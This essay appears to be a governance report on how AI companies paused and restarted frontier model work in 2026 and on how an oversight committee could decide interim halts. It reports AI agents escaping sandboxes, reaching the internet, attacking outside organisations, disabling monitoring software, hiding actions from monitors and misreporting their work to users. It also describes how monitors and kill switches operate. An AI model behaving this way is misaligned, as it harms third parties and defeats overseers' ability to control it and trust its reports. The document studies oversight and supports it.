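The June 27 advice is the clearest public example of a missed danger at an AI company. The responders had already connected the activity to the evaluation, so they knew what to stop. Halting the test would have lost OpenAI some time and evidence, but no customer depended on it. The responders did not know that an attack would follow, and many odd results in a cyber evaluation are probably harmless, but these agents had already behaved suspiciously in a test of their ability to break into computers.

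Familiarity with earlier incidents may have made the decision harder. One OpenAI employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while," and people who have seen several incidents end harmlessly may expect the next one to do the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior. In some cases a model was rewarded after getting around its restrictions. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations.

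Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee took part in the decisions before the attack. If the responders' advice went no further, a few technical staff in effect made the interim decision, and the committee, which had the authority to require safety measures, never considered it.

After the attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research computing clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI said in July that it was regularly briefing the SSC on the new controls and their impact. These briefings would have let the committee object, but they are not evidence that it approved the halt or decided when work could resume.

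### The August pauses

OpenAI's next decision concerned Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

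OpenAI acted quickly on a possibility, without waiting for proof, and told the public within a day. Its commitment to halt development at the Critical level also gave it a strong reason to act.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed two more halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model practices tasks, often with access to tools, and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI regarded such runs as among its riskiest work. It was also keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller training runs and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research there first.

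OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for the pause at different times. The August post cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. On the same day, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to act on its commitment to slow down. These accounts can all be true, but they make it hard to tell whether the Critical finding required the pause or management chose it.

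The August post does not identify who made that choice. It uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. It also omits the start and end dates of the two-week pause. It is more specific about future emergencies. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause under this rule, which it did not in June.

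OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for restarting before it had updated the *Preparedness Framework* with safeguards for models at the Critical level, which the April 2025 version had left for later. Ten days before the restart, OpenAI had published a list of new protections, including stronger isolation and wider monitoring. This partly answers the criticism, but a list of improvements is weaker than a standard set in advance. The company was choosing its safeguards while also deciding whether they were good enough, so an outsider would have struggled to say that the restart had come too early.

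OpenAI began releasing the model in early September as GPT-6 Astra. The SSC can halt a release, so it either cleared this one or did not use that power. Clearing it would mean the members had considered the model and agreed to its release, while the committee may never have voted if it simply did not object.

That month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a government adviser who had worked on evaluating frontier models, to its board and to the SSC. He attends the for-profit company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment seems to meet the attorneys general's demand for a second director, in addition to Kolter, who serves only the Foundation. If the four earlier members all remain, the SSC now has five members and cannot tie when everyone votes yes or no.

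On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during evaluations. It had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. There was a good case for stopping the evaluations because they had caused the harm.

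### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models got onto the internet through a configuration error. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed. The model kept going for another two and a half hours, well past the half hour that the August rule gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

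OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The model that escaped may not have come from the run that OpenAI restarted in August. But OpenAI had twice resumed risky work and then had another escape, within about a week the first time and within a month the second.

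News reports differed on what prompted the pause. Most pointed to the escape of September 20. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* placed the pause after OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorization. It also quoted OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," a condition that does not specify a test or who must be confident.

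On September 28, while training was still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI had described the same trade-off in an earlier long-running model, which often kept looking for ways out of its sandbox when previous models would have stopped and returned to the user.

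In The Citizen's fuller quotation, Jain said the model fell short in staying within the scope and authorization it had been given, and in how it reported its work to users. Misreporting is a particular problem for an oversight group, which may have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Jain spoke for the company, and neither report makes clear whether she made the decision, advised on it or only explained it. Beaumont called the result a delay, and The Citizen called it a cancellation. The two differ little in practice until OpenAI releases the model or drops it, but a delay leaves open who must approve the release later.

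The September pause ended on October 1, after eleven days. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before resuming training, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

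This is better evidence for a restart than OpenAI had in July, when it patched a server and resumed three days after the crash. This time it also searched for weaknesses beyond the one that caused the incident, and found several. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result, and its conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety. Earlier in the year, the two groups had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

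### The researchers' letter

Around the time training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. On October 8, the three published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council.

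Much of *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, is about monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, especially by reading its written reasoning. They warn that monitorability is getting worse in frontier models. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a decline in Astra-class models. The three argue that companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on it for safety.

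Reporter.gr, citing CNBC, described the letter as a call to suspend the development of models that would be harder to monitor. That goes somewhat further than the letter, which names no model to suspend and proposes no date or vote. It calls for a limit on future development at OpenAI and its competitors. An oversight group could not carry out that request with one interim halt. It would first have to decide how much loss of monitorability is too much and how to measure it. Still, an SSC that accepted the request would have grounds to delay a model that had shown no problems in testing.

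OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day with a note. In the text printed by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It pointed to its research on the subject but did not promise to hold back any development. None of the three bodies the researchers had addressed signed the note.

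The two sides also disagree about why the three were dismissed. OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting, had asked to have it removed, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working on monitorability commitments between companies, and according to the letter, board members and senior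 executives knew about this work.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons. The dispute still matters to oversight groups, because a committee of part-time directors learns about most problems from employees. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the SSC has dedicated staff. If employees think that talking to an outside evaluator could get them fired, the committee may hear about the next event like that of June 27 too late or not at all. OpenAI's denial would reassure employees more if they knew which contacts were allowed. The letter asks for written rules on working with outside safety organizations, which the company could publish without discussing anyone's dismissal.

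### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, chief executive Dario Amodei announced several measures in an essay, including postponing pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that the company had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

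Anthropic delayed training because it wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation, and it moved engineers from improving the models to security and monitoring. Amodei stressed that no safety incident, or reasonable suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. He said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research runs continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

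Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, so the delay is more like a schedule change than an emergency stop. Unlike many of the year's halts, it has a minimum length and a review date. But the test for ending it is whether Anthropic is satisfied, much as OpenAI's test had been whether OpenAI was confident.

Anthropic also introduced an automatic delay. After it trains a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The delay gives an oversight group two weeks to examine a model before that use begins, without anyone having to propose a halt or win a vote. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors, and Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it.

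Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

### Who acted first

The table compares the year's halts and delays. A dash means the table does not cover that point, though a public record of it may exist.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Review by another body |
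|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 12 (possibly before 2026) | OpenAI models, two delays | SSC requested the delays | — | — |
| June 12 | Public and restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | 19 days until Fable's worldwide return | — |
| June | Release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Until July | — |
| July | OpenAI research runs with code execution or internet tools | OpenAI; body not named | Lifted case by case | SSC received briefings |
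| August 7 | Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI; body not named | Lifted case by case | — |
| Announced August 18 | RL training of OpenAI models intended for release | OpenAI; body not named | Two weeks | — |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | OpenAI; body not named | Until August 28 | — |
| Announced August 31 | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | — | Several weeks for the environments | — |
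| September 20 | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI; body not named | 11 days | — |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reason | No release date given | — |
| Announced November 30 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic; its chief executive announced it | At least six weeks | — |

Technical staff often had the first chance to act. Responders judged the suspicious activity in June, and OpenAI's August rule makes the safety, security and research teams responsible for pausing a run. Management then appears to have decided on the longer halts, which is consistent with OpenAI's written procedure, but the company's announcements rarely distinguish who proposed a halt from who approved it. Evidence of the board committee's involvement comes mainly from Kolter's testimony and the July briefings.

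None of these accounts includes a vote count. In some cases there may have been no vote, since OpenAI's Leadership could order a two-week pause without a group vote. But if the SAG or the SSC did vote, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was unanimous or narrow, or whether any members recused themselves.

It is equally hard to tell whether a wider body confirmed a halt. Most halts with known dates ended within three weeks, which is some evidence that companies can stop briefly without stopping for good. A halt that short could also end before a full board meets. If no larger body reviews the evidence during the halt, the people who imposed it also decide when it ends, and their interim decision is the only decision made.

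The public record also overrepresents decisions to stop, because a company has much more reason to announce that it paused training than that it rejected a proposed pause. The advice of June 27 became public only because the agents later attacked another company, which led to an investigation. Similar advice that did no harm would probably have stayed in an internal log.

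## From first alarm to restart

An interim halt can have six stages. Somebody raises an alarm, and somebody stops the activity. The oversight group decides whether the stop was justified and, if it was, extends it for a limited time. The group then refers the matter to the wider body, which decides whether and how the system restarts. Dividing the decision this way lets the first person act on very little evidence, because others will check that person's judgment within hours. OpenAI's responders on June 27 had only a suspicion, which was enough for an hour's halt but would have been a poor basis for a month-long one.

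### One worker, one hour

Hastings-Woodhouse works out most of these stages in her 2025 proposal for a government AI project. In her design, technical teams report what their models can do at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the computing power behind a model has grown by a set amount. They also report as soon as a model shows any capability on a prepared list. She wants the level that triggers a report to sit well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have time to think before they have to act.

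Other alarms come from a person who has seen something worrying. A technical worker who suspects an extreme and imminent risk needs to contact only one colleague, a more senior employee on rotating duty, to get a training run stopped. While on duty, this contact stays away from the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk someone out of stopping it. The President could order a halt through the same contact, since the data center would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

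Longer pauses need more senior approval. The worker justifies the halt within about an hour, and a credible threat reaches the board within several more hours. Before training resumes, the technical team has to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing would be safe enough.

Governments have sent urgent messages within deadlines this tight before. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a channel for intelligence about immediate threats. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified report which found that, in its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. But the people who receive a strange test result at night still have to work out what it means, which is harder than delivering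 the message.

The one-hour limit is partly a defense against sabotage through false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker rule, under which workers could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. The model would keep running during the review, which matters more the faster people could lose control of it. Some researchers think an AI that improved itself might far surpass humans within hours or even minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. She concludes that the most cautious policy is to give everyone the power to stop a run immediately.

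The one-hour limit caps the damage from each false alarm, but not the number of alarms. An employee who stopped a run every day would delay the project by an hour a day and take up the time of everyone who reads the justifications. Managers could look into repeated false alarms, but they would have to do it gently, because an engineer who sees a colleague punished for a mistaken stop may not risk stopping a run herself.

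In the Friday example, an engineer who saw the result at 3 p.m. could stop the test run at once, and the compliance staff would have her reasons by 4 p.m. The five-member oversight group could meet that evening. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the board would hear about it the same night, but the company's board does not meet for two weeks. The limited extension, which lasts only a few hours in her design, therefore becomes the longest stage of the halt.

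### Alarms and switches at OpenAI

OpenAI has automated part of the first two stages. Before the Hugging Face attack, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was frontier training runs and models in internal use, and did not monitor every run that used tools. The system it announced in August inspects a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and what it wrote while reasoning.

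According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have the half hour described earlier to confirm that the alarm is false. So a run could continue for an hour after the concern surfaces, even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use.

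In November OpenAI introduced a faster switch. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the model produces nothing more for it. The check is in this software because research code changes too often to be a reliable place for a safety device. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of the output.

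CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that those 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. The switch would not have helped on June 27, when the responders decided against stopping, but it might have helped on September 20, when an automatic shutdown failed. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the switch, how often staff have used it, or how many stops followed false alerts.

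The table sets OpenAI's arrangements beside Hastings-Woodhouse's. A dash marks a point the table does not cover.

| Stage | Hastings-Woodhouse's design | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Technical worker; suspicion of extreme, imminent risk | Automated monitors; alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces |
| Immediate stop | Worker, through the duty contact; at once | Safety, security and research teams; within 30 minutes of the alert unless they show it is false |
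| Group decision | Compliance and risk teams; written reasons within an hour | SAG recommends and Leadership decides; no deadline |
| Limited extension | More senior approval as the pause lengthens | — |
| Referral | Board and a senior official; several more hours, if the threat is credible | SSC oversees; no deadline |
| Restart | Board; safety case | Safety review to enter a new stage; approved safety case for research jobs that run agents |

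OpenAI's procedure is much more precise about the first hour than about the following weeks. It sets how many minutes an on-duty engineer has to check an alarm, but the published rules don't specify how many days a halt may last before someone has to review it.

### Do workers use the power to stop?

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea of worker authority from industry. At Toyota, anyone on a production line who suspects a problem with quality or safety can pull a cable to stop the line while staff deal with it. In construction and manufacturing, many employers have stop-work authority programs, which let employees refuse dangerous work without fear of retaliation. The US Supreme Court recognized a related right in *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), which protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury.

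She notes that the legal right is narrower than the power she wants for AI staff, because it lets a person decline a task but not halt the project for everyone. The Toyota cable is closer to that power, but a worker on a car line can often see the defect, while the engineer on Friday has 3 odd runs out of 50 and no explanation.

The evidence that these powers exist is much stronger than the evidence that people use them. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the practice common and effective but gives no figures for how often Toyota's workers pull the cable or anyone invokes stop-work authority. Her strongest evidence is about speaking up in aviation. Simulations and accident records show that accidents often follow a failure to communicate, particularly from junior crew to senior, and airlines now train junior crew to be assertive. This supports giving engineers a way to raise an alarm but does not show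 that they would stop an expensive training run on their own authority.

The Massachusetts escalator accident is a reason for doubt. None of the riders pressed the stop button, though Perez reports that two pulled briefly at the trapped man before moving on, so some people were willing to help. An engineer has training that those riders lacked, but she also has a job to lose, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept US government employees from using official channels for dissent.

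AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many times staff stopped a run, how long each stop lasted, and how many stops proved unnecessary. If a large company recorded no unnecessary stops in a year of risky training, the most likely explanation would be that its employees were afraid to stop anything.

### What the group needs to see

On Friday evening, the five members should start by getting the test results from the people who ran the test. They need the records of the three bad runs, including the model's written reasoning, and a sample of the other 47. A summary could omit the most important detail, such as whether the model had identified the software it switched off as a tool for monitoring it.

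The committee would use the incident log to check whether something similar has happened before. A strange result is more concerning if it is the ninth of its kind since spring. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but a committee that saw each incident separately could easily miss such a pattern. The log should come from the security or monitoring team, since the team that trained the model has more reason to treat each event as a one-off.

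The members also need to hear from anyone who disagrees with the recommendation in front of them. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal models this on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, an employee who disagrees on a technical question can take the matter to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the result. Her proposal would let a representative speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. No panel could finish such a review in one night, but the chair could still ask whether anyone on the technical team objects and attach a page from the objector to the board's papers.

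An AI system may summarize much of this material for the group. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand," as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A group with only one evening has even more reason to rely on such summaries, so at least one member should read some of the original records.

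### The outside evaluators

OpenAI's committees gained another possible source of evidence on November 16, 2026, when the company announced agreements with four organizations whose staff will assess its models and safeguards, in most cases from inside the company. Apollo Research, one of the four, had recently argued for such arrangements in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which pointed out that outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in development.

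The four have different tasks.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.

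- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a technical contractor than an inspector.

All of this falls short of what Altman promised in September, when he said outside evaluators would have "employee-like access." Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment for the work, and it can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

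If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where assessors could see what employees tell one another. The newsletter thezvi reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

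Critics disagree about the program's value. Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what investigators examine. Thezvi welcomes the work and the choice of organizations, but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

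Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The November agreements allow more than the six days on site that the Hugging Face investigators had. But METR's new assignment at OpenAI is narrower than the broad survey of misbehavior it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged.

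The restrictions on access matter more to an oversight group than the restrictions on publishing. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the SSC and can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee may therefore learn about internal models that the public report has to leave out, and it might need to halt those models before release. But if the assessors never speak to the engineer who saw the problem, they can't tell the committee about it.

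The assessments are also too slow for an emergency, since a six-week study cannot explain Friday's result by Monday. A study completed beforehand could show the group how far to trust the company's tests, which would make Friday's result easier to interpret. The agreements would be more useful in an emergency if they let the SSC call in an assessor who already had a badge and a computer on site.

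### How much to stop, and what to keep

A group that extends a halt can stop the whole model, take away one tool, or cut off one group of users. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest restriction that closes every route to the suspected harm. The Friday model could switch off its monitoring software only because it could run commands. Removing that ability would close the known route and still let employees draft text with the model, so most of them would keep a useful product.

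That reasoning holds only if the group understands the fault. If the model switched off its monitor because it had learned to avoid supervision in general, it may also behave badly without using tools, for example by giving misleading answers about its own tests. The less the group knows about the cause, the wider the first stop should be. The group can narrow the stop as engineers rule out explanations.

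A narrow stop may also leave an agentic system running elsewhere, Perez warns. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their improvised board. Control Room can stop a single job, which works well for a single faulty experiment. If the cooperating agents had belonged to many separate jobs, stopping one job would have left most of them running. The group should therefore check what the system has been communicating with before deciding how much to stop.

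Restricting access by user group works best when investigators keep their access, because a halt for everyone also shuts out the people trying to find the cause. The five members could withdraw the model from several hundred employees and leave it available to a dozen safety researchers in an isolated setting. To do this, the company has to be able to tell those groups apart, which Anthropic could not do in June.

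Whatever the group stops, it should order staff to keep the evidence, including at least the exact version of the model, the records of its actions and reasoning, the test setup, the monitoring alerts, and any messages between agents. When OpenAI rebuilt a crashed server in July, it also wiped the agents' message board. The repair may have been routine, but it left less evidence for reviewers. METR's November assessment relies on saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records, so a developer that deletes such material limits what any later review can find.

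Old records can also reveal harm that nobody noticed at the time. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence used to justify a stop. He found no AI law that fully covers what to preserve or when a system may resume.

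The group should also record its reasoning. A short note written on Friday night, listing what the members knew and what they were unsure of, would let the board judge the decision by the evidence available at the time. Without one, everybody's memory of what they knew will shift to fit what the engineers discover the following week.

### When the time runs out

In the earlier example, the halt expires on day ten, four days before the board meets. The rules could let it lapse, keep it in force, or replace it with a restriction.

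If the halt lapses by default, the group may miss a real danger. The model returns to several hundred employees because a deadline passed, even if the engineers have found nothing reassuring. Anyone who wants the model back can wait, and an executive who controls the board's agenda can delay its discussion until the halt expires. The advantage of this default is that it puts pressure on supporters of the halt to produce evidence. It suits cases in which the possible harm is small or easy to undo.

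If a halt continues by default, the more likely error is a false stop. Delay helps the people who want the model off, and a precautionary halt can last for months without anyone having defended it. This default suits a possible catastrophe, where a few extra days offline do little harm by comparison. OpenAI chose the same default for Control Room, which blocks all model output to research jobs if the service itself fails. That works well for software because the blocked researchers will notice an outage immediately and demand a repair. A board's failure to meet is harder to fix, so if halts continue by default, the board should be required to meet within a few days.

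Under the third rule, the model comes back on day ten in a limited form, for example without the ability to run code. This makes both errors smaller, but either can still happen. If the group has misunderstood the fault, the restricted model may remain dangerous. If the restriction causes little inconvenience, nobody may bother to review it, and customers or employees may permanently lose a harmless feature. The group also has to write the restriction when it imposes the halt. If it specifies only "appropriate limits," somebody will have to invent them on day ten, probably under pressure to keep them light.

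For the Friday model, the restriction is probably the best of the three options if engineers have found no sign of trouble in the model's work without tools. If they have found signs of trouble, or have not had time to look, the full halt should continue until the board meets. The group could avoid most of the difficulty by checking the board's calendar and setting the expiry for day sixteen, two days after the board's meeting.

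### Conditions for restarting

Restarting a system requires stronger evidence than stopping it, and safety cases are a way to demand that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to safety-critical industries, which used them long before AI developers did. With a safety case, the team that wants to resume after an alarm has to show that the model is safe enough, so the skeptics on the committee don't have to show that it is dangerous.

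Even if no alarm had sounded, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before and after a model's pretraining, before employees use it, and before it gets access to new systems or data. Each case would include a plan for emergencies that arise after internal use begins. She wants the board to set a numerical limit on risk where it can, and compares this with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

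No one can yet calculate such a number for an advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, and she proposes that the project stop at the checkpoint if it cannot make one. That standard could turn a two-week interim halt into a permanent ban. The board could instead ask for a safety case covering only the fault that caused the alarm and the uses it wants to restore.

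For the Friday model, such a case would explain why the model switched off its monitor, describe the repair and show that the repair works. Repeating the original test would not be enough, because a model that still misbehaved in 6 percent of runs, as this one did, would get through 50 runs without a fault about one time in 22. Engineers would need roughly 300 clean runs in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. That figure holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes tell tests from real use, and warns that hasty attempts to correct bad behavior can reinforce it. A model trained in a hurry not to switch off its monitor might learn to switch it off less visibly.

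OpenAI moved toward such conditions on September 28, during its eleven-day pause, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

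Six weeks later, according to Raj, every research job that used a model as an agent had to have an approved safety case. OpenAI had probably not solved the scientific problem in the meantime, so an approved case may fall well short of the ideal it described in September. The requirement is still useful because someone must write down why a job is safe before it starts, and a committee can check that document after an alarm. How useful it is depends on who approves the cases, which Raj does not report.

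OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to a new stage. During research, the model trains without live internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behavior. After research, employees can give the model much wider access, including to Slack and the company's code, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. OpenAI then depends more on the model behaving well.

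These stages let an oversight group send a model back to an earlier one. If the Friday result appeared during internal use, the group could return the model to the research stage and require it to pass the review again. The weakness is that a model could advance without either the SAG or the SSC having looked at it, because OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Not For Private Gain treats the speed of a restart after partial repairs as a safety decision for which the nonprofit must answer. On that view, the SSC should approve the restart after a serious halt before it happens, not just be briefed afterward.

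OpenAI's proposal of November 30 would apply conditions of this kind across the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common yardstick. Perplexity tracks ability better than safety, so it could help the board decide when a developer must submit a new safety case, but not whether to accept it.

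The board can also restart a system in steps, much as Anthropic's models returned in stages in June. The Friday model could go first to the safety researchers, then to employees without tools, then to employees with tools, and finally to customers. The board could use evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. If the model misbehaved again, the company would know which change came just before, and it would have fewer users to cut off.

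## How many votes to stop and how many to restart

Suppose the five people who meet on Friday evening still disagree after reading the test records. Two want to halt the model and three want to let it run. Whether they halt it depends on how many votes a halt needs, which OpenAI has not published for either of its groups. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, describes a similar committee vote about a dangerous model and has a separate ending for each result.

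According to voting theory, the best number of votes to require depends mostly on how the harm of halting a safe system compares with the harm of letting an unsafe one run, how often members judge correctly, and how often they make the same mistakes.

### One person deciding alone

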